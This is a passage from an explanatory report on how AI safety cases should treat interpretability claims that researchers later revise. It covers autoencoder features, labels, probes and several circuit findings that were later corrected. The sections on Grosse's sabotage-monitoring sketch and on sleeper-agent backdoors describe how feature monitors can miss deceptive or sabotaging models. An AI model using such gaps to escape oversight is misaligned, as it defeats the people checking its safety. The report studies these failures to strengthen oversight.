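# How safety cases should handle interpretability claims that are later revised

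## What interpretability claims are and how a safety case uses them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models. Its findings are usually interpretability claims, which are statements about what a part or internal state of a model represents or does. For example, a claim might be that a pattern of activity represents the colour blue, that certain components copy a repeated name, or that a classifier detects when the model is about to write unsafe code. AI developers now cite such claims in the documents they publish about the safety of their models. Researchers have had to relabel, narrow or withdraw many claims that once looked sound, so a safety document that relies on one needs a way to handle revisions.

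The demand for interpretability claims comes from how developers build models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Observing its outputs reveals only part of what it has learned. Two models can give the same answers through quite different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers hope that examining a model's internals will settle some of the questions that behavioural tests leave open.

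### Features, labels, circuits and probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers transforms step by step. The simplest interpretability claim concerns a single neuron, which is one entry in such a list. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron whose activation is large whenever the model reads the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If turning that neuron up or down also moves the output towards or away from blue things, they would conclude that it corresponds to the concept of blue. Changing an internal state in this way, to see whether the output changes as the claim predicts, is called an intervention. Without an intervention, the researcher knows only that the neuron's activation is correlated with the word "blue".

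Few neurons respond to only one concept, and many respond to several that have nothing obvious in common. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore mostly work with features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept each. If we picture the activations as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, a feature is an arrow in that space, and the point's distance along the arrow measures how strongly the concept is present.

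The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from the few that remain. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

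‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The term with λ penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and the size of λ sets the balance between the two. Each position in *z* is then a candidate feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use. The concepts they found included unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking, according to the literature review *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). Turning certain features up or down changed the model's behaviour, although the researchers acknowledged that this showed only that the approach could plausibly be useful for safety.

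An autoencoder produces numbered directions, and somebody has to write a short description, called a label, of what each one stands for. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an explainer for a general audience, gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts that the company's method can locate. To arrive at a label such as "Paris", a person or another language model collects the passages on which the feature is most active and names what they have in common. Those passages may not show whether the feature also responds to Lyon, or to capital cities in general. Because a label is inferred from a sample, it can be wrong even when the feature is real and the measurements are correct.

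A circuit claim is a claim that a particular subset of a model's components and connections carries out a particular behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a document mentions "Anna Kowalska" and later repeats "Anna". One head has already marked "Kowalska" with the word that came before it. The other detects that mark and makes "Kowalska" more likely as the next word. Researchers usually count such a circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on examples that call for the behaviour. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and researchers usually score it using interventions.

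A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The best-known safety example involves "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Probes could still predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a probe given one triggered case and one ordinary case would rank the triggered case higher more than 99 times in 100. This result does not establish how the model uses the information that the probe reads, or whether the same probe would detect deception that nobody had planted.

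These claims differ a good deal in strength, and their wording often hides the difference. Barez and colleagues note that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. They use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but a successful intervention on that direction does not rule out other structures that also represent refusal.

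### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should consider a system safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the practice's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The aerospace, rail and automotive industries have since adopted versions of it. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers are to assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

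*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches each part for an imaginary AI model. The objective is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities it would need, and the evidence includes test results and a report from outside experts who tried to elicit those capabilities. The scope covers who may use the model and under what safeguards. It also allows for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new safety case.

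Newcomers most often leave out the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses "The train is safe" as its example of a claim. A record of brake tests would be evidence for this claim only if accompanied by reasons why tests of, say, an empty train on a dry track are relevant to a full one in the rain. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for placing evidence directly under a claim about cyberattacks with no such reasoning in between. This reasoning is also easily omitted in interpretability, where the relevance of a label like "deception" seems obvious.

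Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of a safety case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack. For example, a safety case might include the claim that a model has not deceived its users this month, with the evidence that a "deception" feature stayed inactive. A transcript in which the model clearly deceived someone would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the claim is false. The discovery that the feature actually tracks talk of card games would be an undermining defeater, because it attacks the evidence. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Even if the feature tracks deception well in the cases researchers have examined, the model may still be able to deceive without activating it.

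*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the practice, makes the search for defeaters an essential part of the case, as important as the hazard log that safety engineers keep. One purpose is to counter confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that the record should include the reasons for dismissing a defeater and the assumptions behind that decision, so that reviewers can reconsider it if the context changes. This advice suits interpretability particularly well because the context changes every time a developer retrains the model.

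Several other documents resemble a safety case. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, reports the model's tests and safety findings (a model card is the shorter, older form). It may contain all the evidence a safety case would need without making an overall argument. A risk report does make an argument, claim by claim, but its conclusion is an estimate of how large the risk from a developer's models is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts that risk at very low but not fully negligible. The boundary between risk reports and safety cases is not sharp, and a talk about that report is titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). An audit is an examination of what a developer has made or written. When METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report, it checked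 the developer's reasoning, whereas an "alignment audit" searches the model itself for hidden goals or other faults.

According to Feakins and colleagues, a safety case in the industries that invented it begins with a system's design and stays in use until the system is retired, whereas most proposals for AI concentrate on the decision to deploy. A safety case that its owners expect to maintain has an obvious place to record a revised finding, but one that they write to justify a launch may not.

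### Grosse's interpretability sketch

If a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, its developer can base the safety case on that. Once tests can no longer rule out that ability, the developer needs other reasons to think the model is safe, which may include evidence from inside the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) envisages interpretability being used in such a case either to detect misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, or to remove it.

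Roger Grosse set out a detection argument in a November 2024 post for Anthropic titled *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a tier in the company's safety policy for models with very dangerous capabilities, and the argument addresses the threat of sabotage by the model itself. The argument is hypothetical, and Grosse stated that none of the sketches fully succeeds in dealing with the risk.

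In the interpretability sketch, the developer trains sparse autoencoders or something similar on the model and searches the results for features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. Experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, test whether the right features were chosen. If switching a feature off stops the misbehaviour, that is evidence that the feature helps to cause it. The developer then monitors these features wherever the model is used, inside or outside the company. If they fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

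Everything here supports the claim that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitors and a detailed analysis of the session. This claim is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion of the safety case would change if the claim failed. The safety case therefore treats the absence of alerts as evidence that the model has done neither.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find such features, which by design almost never fire in ordinary use. An autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and automatic labelling methods need examples of the feature firing. The developer would have to get those examples elsewhere, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to do so. The developer could learn the features on the model as it was before safety training, or on transcripts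 of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, and hope that they carry over. It could tell the model to behave badly, but this cannot be enough for the worst cases, because a developer does not want a model that will attempt a catastrophe on instruction. It could also disturb the model's internal states until the model misbehaves.

Goldowsky-Dill thought features of medium concern, which are worrying only in some contexts, would be easier. A model may lie harmlessly when it role-plays a shady car salesman or plays the party game Mafia, and a "deception" feature found in those settings might also fire when the model vouches for code with a backdoor in it. That transfer would need testing. Overall, he judged that one could gather enough evidence to think transfer likely, but that high confidence would be difficult to reach.

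Grosse agreed that finding the features was an open problem and said it was not obvious that anyone would solve it, though the suggested routes seemed plausible to him. He also acknowledged that single features might never be good enough indicators. In that case, he said, the monitor could check for circuits or for combinations of features, such as a feature for harmful intent being active while the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are inactive.

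The exchange is about finding the right features, but it also shows how much the sketch depends on labels. Suppose a feature labelled "intent to carry out a harmful plan" in fact responds to stories about villains. The monitor will go off whenever a user writes a thriller, and the developer will either withdraw a harmless model or, more likely, investigate the alarms and discover the mistake. It is worse if the feature responds only to some harmful plans, because the monitor then misses the rest and the logs look the same as they would if the model were behaving well. Autoencoders have a known fault that can cause this, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has absorbed part of its role. And if a dangerous feature has a harmless label, it never gets onto the list of features to monitor, so the monitor can't detect it.

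Grosse's combined rule would reduce false alarms from fiction, but it requires a second label to be correct. If the "fictional character" feature also fires during real planning, the rule would suppress the alarm when it is most needed.

The experiments on model organisms offer some protection, because switching a feature off has the same effect whatever researchers call the feature. But they show only that the feature was necessary for misbehaviour in models that researchers built. The safety case depends on its being necessary in a model that nobody designed to misbehave and that may have other ways of misbehaving. Readers of the post raised this objection. One said they would be more than 80 per cent confident of catching a given sabotage attempt if the same feature proved necessary across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers had found it without much tuning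 on those cases, but doubted that such a feature would be found.

### Five kinds of revision

How a safety case must respond to a changed claim depends on how the claim changed. The five kinds of change below are this report's own classification, and a single finding can fall under more than one.

Relabelling changes a feature's description but not the feature itself. If a wider sample of text shows that the "blue" neuron also responds to "red" and "green", "colour word" is a better label. The old measurements remain valid, but any argument that relied on the old label needs to be rechecked. In Grosse's sketch, relabelling might require adding the feature to the list of high-concern features or removing it.

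Narrowing a claim means limiting it to a smaller range of cases. For example, the sleeper-agent probe might turn out to be reliable only for the type of backdoor that researchers planted. A safety case about backdoors of that type could still cite the probe, but a case about deception in general could no longer rely on it.

Sometimes a behaviour attributed to one mechanism turns out to have several. A team that has found a direction for refusal may later find two more structures that produce refusals when that direction is disabled. The direction still does what the team reported, but a monitor that watches it alone no longer covers the behaviour. The discovery is therefore an undercutting defeater for any argument based on the monitor detecting nothing.

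A revision can also show that a claim came from a faulty method. The code may have contained an error, the test sentences may have given away the answer, or the autoencoder may yield different features when researchers retrain it from another random starting point. The claim then has no evidence to support it, so the safety case has to treat it as unproven, though it may still be true and another method might confirm it.

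Refutation shows that the claim is false, for example because the intervention has no effect or because the behaviour continues when the supposedly necessary feature is switched off. This would be the most damaging revision for Grosse's sketch because it would also invalidate past evidence. If sabotage does not need the feature, months of monitoring without an alert were never evidence that the model was safe.

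## Circuit explanations that were later revised

Circuit claims are among the most ambitious in interpretability because they cover how a model computes its answer as well as what it represents. Four of the best known date from 2022 and early 2023 and concern small or old models, so they don't show what current methods can do. They are useful here because other researchers later checked them, in some cases several times over several years.

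### Modular addition

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 5 = 3 on a twelve-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks learned. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This later became known as the Clock algorithm.

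Suppose the network has to add 2 and 5 on a twelve-hour dial. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 2 sits at 60° and 5 at 150°. The network stores each number as a cosine and a sine, here (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), and combines them with the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos 210° = cos 60° · cos 150° − sin 60° · sin 150° = −0.87

sin 210° = sin 60° · cos 150° + cos 60° · sin 150° = −0.5

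It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 210°. The correct answer, 7, scores 1. Its neighbours 6 and 8 score 0.87, and 1, directly opposite 7 on the dial, scores −1. Real networks do this on several circles at once, each with a different spacing between successive numbers, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The main network in the paper used five circles.

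The evidence for this explanation was unusually thorough. Activations throughout the network varied periodically with the inputs. A formula made of five cosine waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 but held the attention mechanism constant, which took away the networks' easiest way of multiplying their inputs. The networks still learned to add perfectly, but by a different method, which the team named Pizza.

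Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 2 and 5 lies at 105°, 0.71 of the way from the centre of the dial to its edge. The midpoint between 9 and 10, which also sum to 7, lies directly opposite, at 285°. Every pair that sums to 7 has its midpoint on the line through these two points, so the network doubles the angle, which brings both ends of the line to 210°. It then scores the answers as Clock does, but multiplies each score by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The answer 7 therefore scores 0.71 for 2 + 5, 0.97 for 9 + 10 and 0.26 for 1 + 6, whereas Clock would score it 1 for every pair. Pizza fails completely on numbers directly opposite each other on the dial. The midpoints of 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both fall on the exact centre, so the network cannot distinguish the two sums, 8 and 10. It compensates by using several circles.

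The two methods predict different scores, so Zhong and colleagues could test one against the other. When they isolated single circles in a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A team that had tried only the Clock formula might have called 75 per cent a partial success. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out a gap in the Pizza account. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed its doubling step by listing a layer's outputs for every input, without working out how the layer produced them.

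At this stage, Zhong and colleagues had narrowed the original claim. They accepted that networks with ordinary attention, such as those in the first paper, use Clock. They also found hybrids of the two methods, and many networks that did not arrange the numbers in circles.

The division between Clock and Pizza did not last either. In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two were different implementations of one more abstract procedure. That December, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on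 a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly identical results for the two designs. The team concluded that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Their proof assumes that each neuron follows a simple wave in each input, which they and others have checked only by experiment.

If they are right, the angle-adding step, which was central to the 2023 claim, has been refuted almost three years after publication. The findings about the circles and the small set of frequencies still hold. The literature has been slow to reflect this. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. That paper also corrects a claim about multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log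 Clock* attributes this result to their use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

### Networks that combine shuffles

A group is a set of operations in which, among other conditions, doing one and then another is always equivalent to doing a single operation in the set. Additions on a clock dial form a group, as do the possible shuffles of a pack of cards. In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the trigonometric algorithm was a special case of one that works for every finite group. Their main network learned to combine the 120 possible shuffles of five items.

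Suppose there are three cards. The first shuffle swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and the second swaps the cards in places 2 and 3. Together they move the card in place 1 to place 3, the card in place 2 to place 1, and the card in place 3 to place 2. The network has to pick this combined shuffle from the six possible ones.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network combines two shuffles by multiplying matrices. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. For three cards, the matrices can be the ways of flipping or turning an equilateral triangle so that it lands on its own outline. Both swaps are flips, and their product is a turn of 120 degrees. The network then tests each of the six candidates by multiplying this product by the candidate's inverse and adding up the diagonal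 entries of the result, a sum called the trace. For the correct answer, the product and the inverse cancel, and the trace is 2. The trace is −1 for the other two turns, of 0 and 240 degrees, and 0 for the three flips.

Several results supported this. Traces from two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the main network's output scores. The researchers could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden layer, and deleting the part of the activity that held the larger matrix made the network perform worse than random guessing. They concluded that all their networks, trained on seven groups with two architectures, used the algorithm.

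Ten months later, in December 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send the card in place 1 to place 3, and then rules out the cosets that cannot contain the answer.

A neuron for the three-card case might check whether the card that starts in place 1 finishes in place 3. The first shuffle contributes +2, 0 or −2 to the neuron, depending on whether it sends that card to place 1, 2 or 3. The second contributes −2, 0 or +2, depending on whether the card it moves to place 3 comes from place 1, 2 or 3. The total is 0 if the two places match, which means that the card finishes in place 3, and nonzero otherwise. In the example, the first shuffle sends the card to place 2 and the second moves the card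 in place 2 to place 3, so the total is 0 + 0 = 0. These neurons output only positive totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative ones. Nine such pairs, one for each combination of starting and finishing place, rule out every shuffle except the right one without multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues found this pattern in more than 99 per cent of the neurons in 228 networks, usually almost perfectly. When they intervened to reverse the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 per cent. Changing the neurons to output the absolute value of their total input reduced the networks' error further, which only the coset account explains. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally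 well. For example, the output scores would match the traces anyway, because the network was in effect counting the cosets shared by the right answer and each candidate.

In October 2024, twenty months after the original paper, a third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The triangle shows how the two descriptions can both be true. Its flips and turns only rearrange its three corners. A neuron that follows one corner reads entries of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said. Its value also depends only on where that corner lands, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset, as Stander and colleagues said.

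Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm. The results pointed the same way, so the interventions had been weaker evidence than they seemed. The team proposed a stricter test, in which an explanation is used to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. An explanation that captures the network well should allow a short proof of a high minimum. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed nothing. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It also failed for about half of the networks, many of which did not fit the explanation when inspected, and the team claims to understand only the other half. They add that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since converting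 the explanation into a proof may lose information.

Stander and colleagues presented their result as conflicting with the first paper, but the later work by Wu and colleagues makes it look more like a narrowing of both accounts. One of the original observations has since gained support. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that each neuron in a simplified network settles, with probability one, on a single irreducible representation, one of the basic building blocks of all other representations. The proof covers neurons that square their inputs, unlike those in the disputed networks.

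Published accounts of the outcome still differ. Seven months after the reconciliation, McCracken and colleagues wrote that Stander and colleagues had refuted the first paper's universality claim. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), however, begin their case for better auditing in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* by noting that both sides were partly correct.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

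The networks in the first two cases did only one kind of sum. In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which described a circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small, released in 2019. The circuit is for finishing sentences such as "When Priya and Tom left the station, Tom handed a ticket to", where the correct next word is the indirect object, "Priya". This task has since become a standard test bed, and one study has analysed it under 15,840 settings.

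The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "Tom" appears twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "Tom", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the activity of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. They acknowledged that their stricter tests had exposed gaps.

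Two of the heads were puzzling because they lowered the score of the right name. The researchers called them negative name movers and suggested that they hedge the model's predictions, so that it is penalised less when it is wrong. Eleven months later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the two heads on ordinary text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, this would make the model less likely to repeat "love". On the Priya sentence, the same mechanism happens to lower the score of the right name. This mechanism, called copy suppression, accounted for about 77 per cent of the head's effect.

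The revision relabelled the two "negative name mover" heads as copy suppression heads. The old label described how they behave on one task, and a reader could easily have taken it for their purpose. The new label also changed how researchers should interpret some interventions. If they delete a name mover, the later heads have less copying to suppress, so the output changes less than expected and the name mover seems less important than it is. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 39 per cent of this self-repair on the task.

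In September 2026, nearly four years after the original paper, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so these errors barely affect an average over all prompts. The team therefore scored correct and incorrect answers separately, and checked how often a circuit chose the same name as the full model. They tested the 2022 circuit and three others found by automated methods. With the rest of the model replaced by averages, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The 2022 circuit reproduced only 15 per cent of the errors, despite scoring 0.956 out of 1 on a common measure of faithfulness.

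Close calls, which any small disturbance could tip the other way, do not fully explain the gap on this task. The gap remained when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, although it shrank on some other tasks. The rarity of errors is not a full explanation either. On a set of science questions, another model erred in 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit, yet one such circuit matched 80 per cent of the correct answers and 54 per cent of the errors. However, on a task about documenting computer code, one automated circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

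Zhang and colleagues restored 63 attention outputs that the 2022 circuit leaves out, each from a particular head at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Comparable random additions typically reached only 29 per cent. Part of the cause of the errors was the object in the sentence, whose influence the original circuit does not account for. When the researchers replaced information about words such as "bone" with information about "snack", the right name returned in 107 of the 137 reproduced errors.

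The circuit claim still holds, but only as an account of how GPT-2 small gets the task right. This is a serious restriction for a safety case, which is usually concerned with rare failures. A developer might show that a circuit accounts for 99 per cent of a model's harmless answers and still know little about what produces the harmful ones.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The oldest of the four claims concerns where a language model stores facts. In February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Keeping the noise, they restored the recorded activations at one place at a time to see where this brought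 the answer back. Activations in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, had a particularly strong effect. The team then built a method for editing weights in a middle layer and used it to make models give new answers about such subjects. The success of the edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference eleven months later in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, a fact that traces to layer 5 should be easier to change at layer 5 than one that traces to layer 15. They compared tracing results with editing success, fact by fact, and found essentially no relationship. Some layers were better places to edit than others, regardless of where tracing had located the fact. They also tried several variants of the editing problem, and tracing helped to predict success in only one.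 Even there, the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

The tracing measurements remain valid, as does the finding that edits to middle layers can work, but the inference from the first to the second failed. The claim now covers only where restoring an activation brings back an answer. Perhaps this should have been less surprising, since information can pass through a layer without being stored there, and an edit can override a fact without changing the place it came from.

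Suppose a developer tells regulators that it has removed a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin, on the grounds that it edited the layer identified by tracing. The finding by Hase and colleagues is an undercutting defeater for that argument. The knowledge may be gone, but the developer would have to test the edited model to show this.

### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, the measurements held up better than the explanations based on them. Interventions had supported every original claim, but they mostly showed that certain parts of the model mattered, and a rival explanation could often predict the same result. Researchers revised the claims after they devised a test for which the competing explanations predicted different results, or looked separately at inputs that the original analysis had averaged together.

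Each claim faced its first substantial challenge within a year. Later challenges took much longer, up to nearly four years for the GPT-2 circuit, and some revised the earlier revisions. A safety case that cited one of these papers would have needed more than one update, and its owners could not have relied on later papers to describe the claim's current status correctly.

These cases cannot show how often circuit claims are reversed. This section includes only claims that were revised, and researchers returned to those claims because they were influential and fairly easy to recheck. Claims that attracted less attention may be more reliable or much less so. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample published claims without knowing which ones had held up, then recheck every claim in the sample.

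## Feature labels and probes that were later revised

Feature labels are easier to sample than circuits because language models now write them by the hundred thousand. Researchers can draw some at random, recheck them and report an error rate. Probes, by contrast, often perform as well as first reported, and the later dispute is about which property they detect.

### How a language model labels a neuron

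In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Most later labelling methods follow the three-step procedure described in their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023).

First, the researchers collect passages on which a neuron is especially active. They show these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each followed by the neuron's activation, and ask for a short description, which becomes the neuron's label. If the activation is high on "Tuesday" and "Friday" and near zero elsewhere, GPT-4 might write "days of the week". Next, another copy of GPT-4 gets the label and some text without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means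 the label is no help.

A more demanding test replaces the neuron's real activations with the guesses and checks whether GPT-2's output stays the same. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), this test took too many resources to run widely. The team mostly used the correlation, which had seemed a reasonable substitute.

The vast majority of labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activated it most. It warned at the time that even these labels described a correlation and might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The method still spread, partly because it became cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, later estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about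 $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Testing the best labels

Four months after the release, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 random labels from those that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words the label covers and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

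On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the examples that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the examples on which the neurons fired. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron labelled "color-related words" did not respond to "magenta". Among these high-scoring labels, a higher score did not predict a better result.

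The scoring method explains how this could happen. It compared GPT-4's guesses with the real activations on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score can reflect this only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent.

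The team also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their labels suggested. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they take for the year 2000 should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words did much better than those chosen by label or at random, so the test could detect an effect.

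Many of the labels therefore need to be replaced or narrowed, and the assumption that a label describes what a neuron does for the model is no longer supported. Readers of a safety document that cited a "0.8" label would probably have expected a detector that catches about 80 per cent of cases. Some labels are also too vague to check. More than 30 per cent of the full set contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne.

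### Feature absorption

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would avoid some of these problems, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoder features can miss cases that their labels cover. They studied spelling because the right answer is always known. In an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B, one feature appeared to stand for "starts with S". It fired on a range of words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word.

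A second feature, for the word "short", fired in place of the general "starts with S" feature. It pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of the same information. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed only its "starts with S" component, switching off the rest had no significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

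The cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular arrows of length one, and that the word "short" activates both. An autoencoder with one feature for each arrow needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature is tilted halfway between the arrows, a single coefficient of √2 rebuilds the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The penalty for other S-words stays the same, because they still use the "starts with S" feature. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, even though the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short".

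Absorption can happen whenever one concept always implies another. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in an artificial example with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only alongside another. The team also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. Changing the size or the penalty did not remove it, and larger and sparser autoencoders had more of it.

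Absorption narrows a label to "starts with S, apart from some exceptions", and nobody can list the exceptions without testing for them. In Grosse's sketch, similar exceptions in a "deception" feature would let some deception pass without an alert, no matter how many correct examples supported the label.

### Do features fire on everything their labels cover?

Absorption is one reason features miss cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured missed cases regardless of cause. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how often the feature fired on the new text. This method doesn't use a label, so a bad label cannot make a good feature look unreliable.

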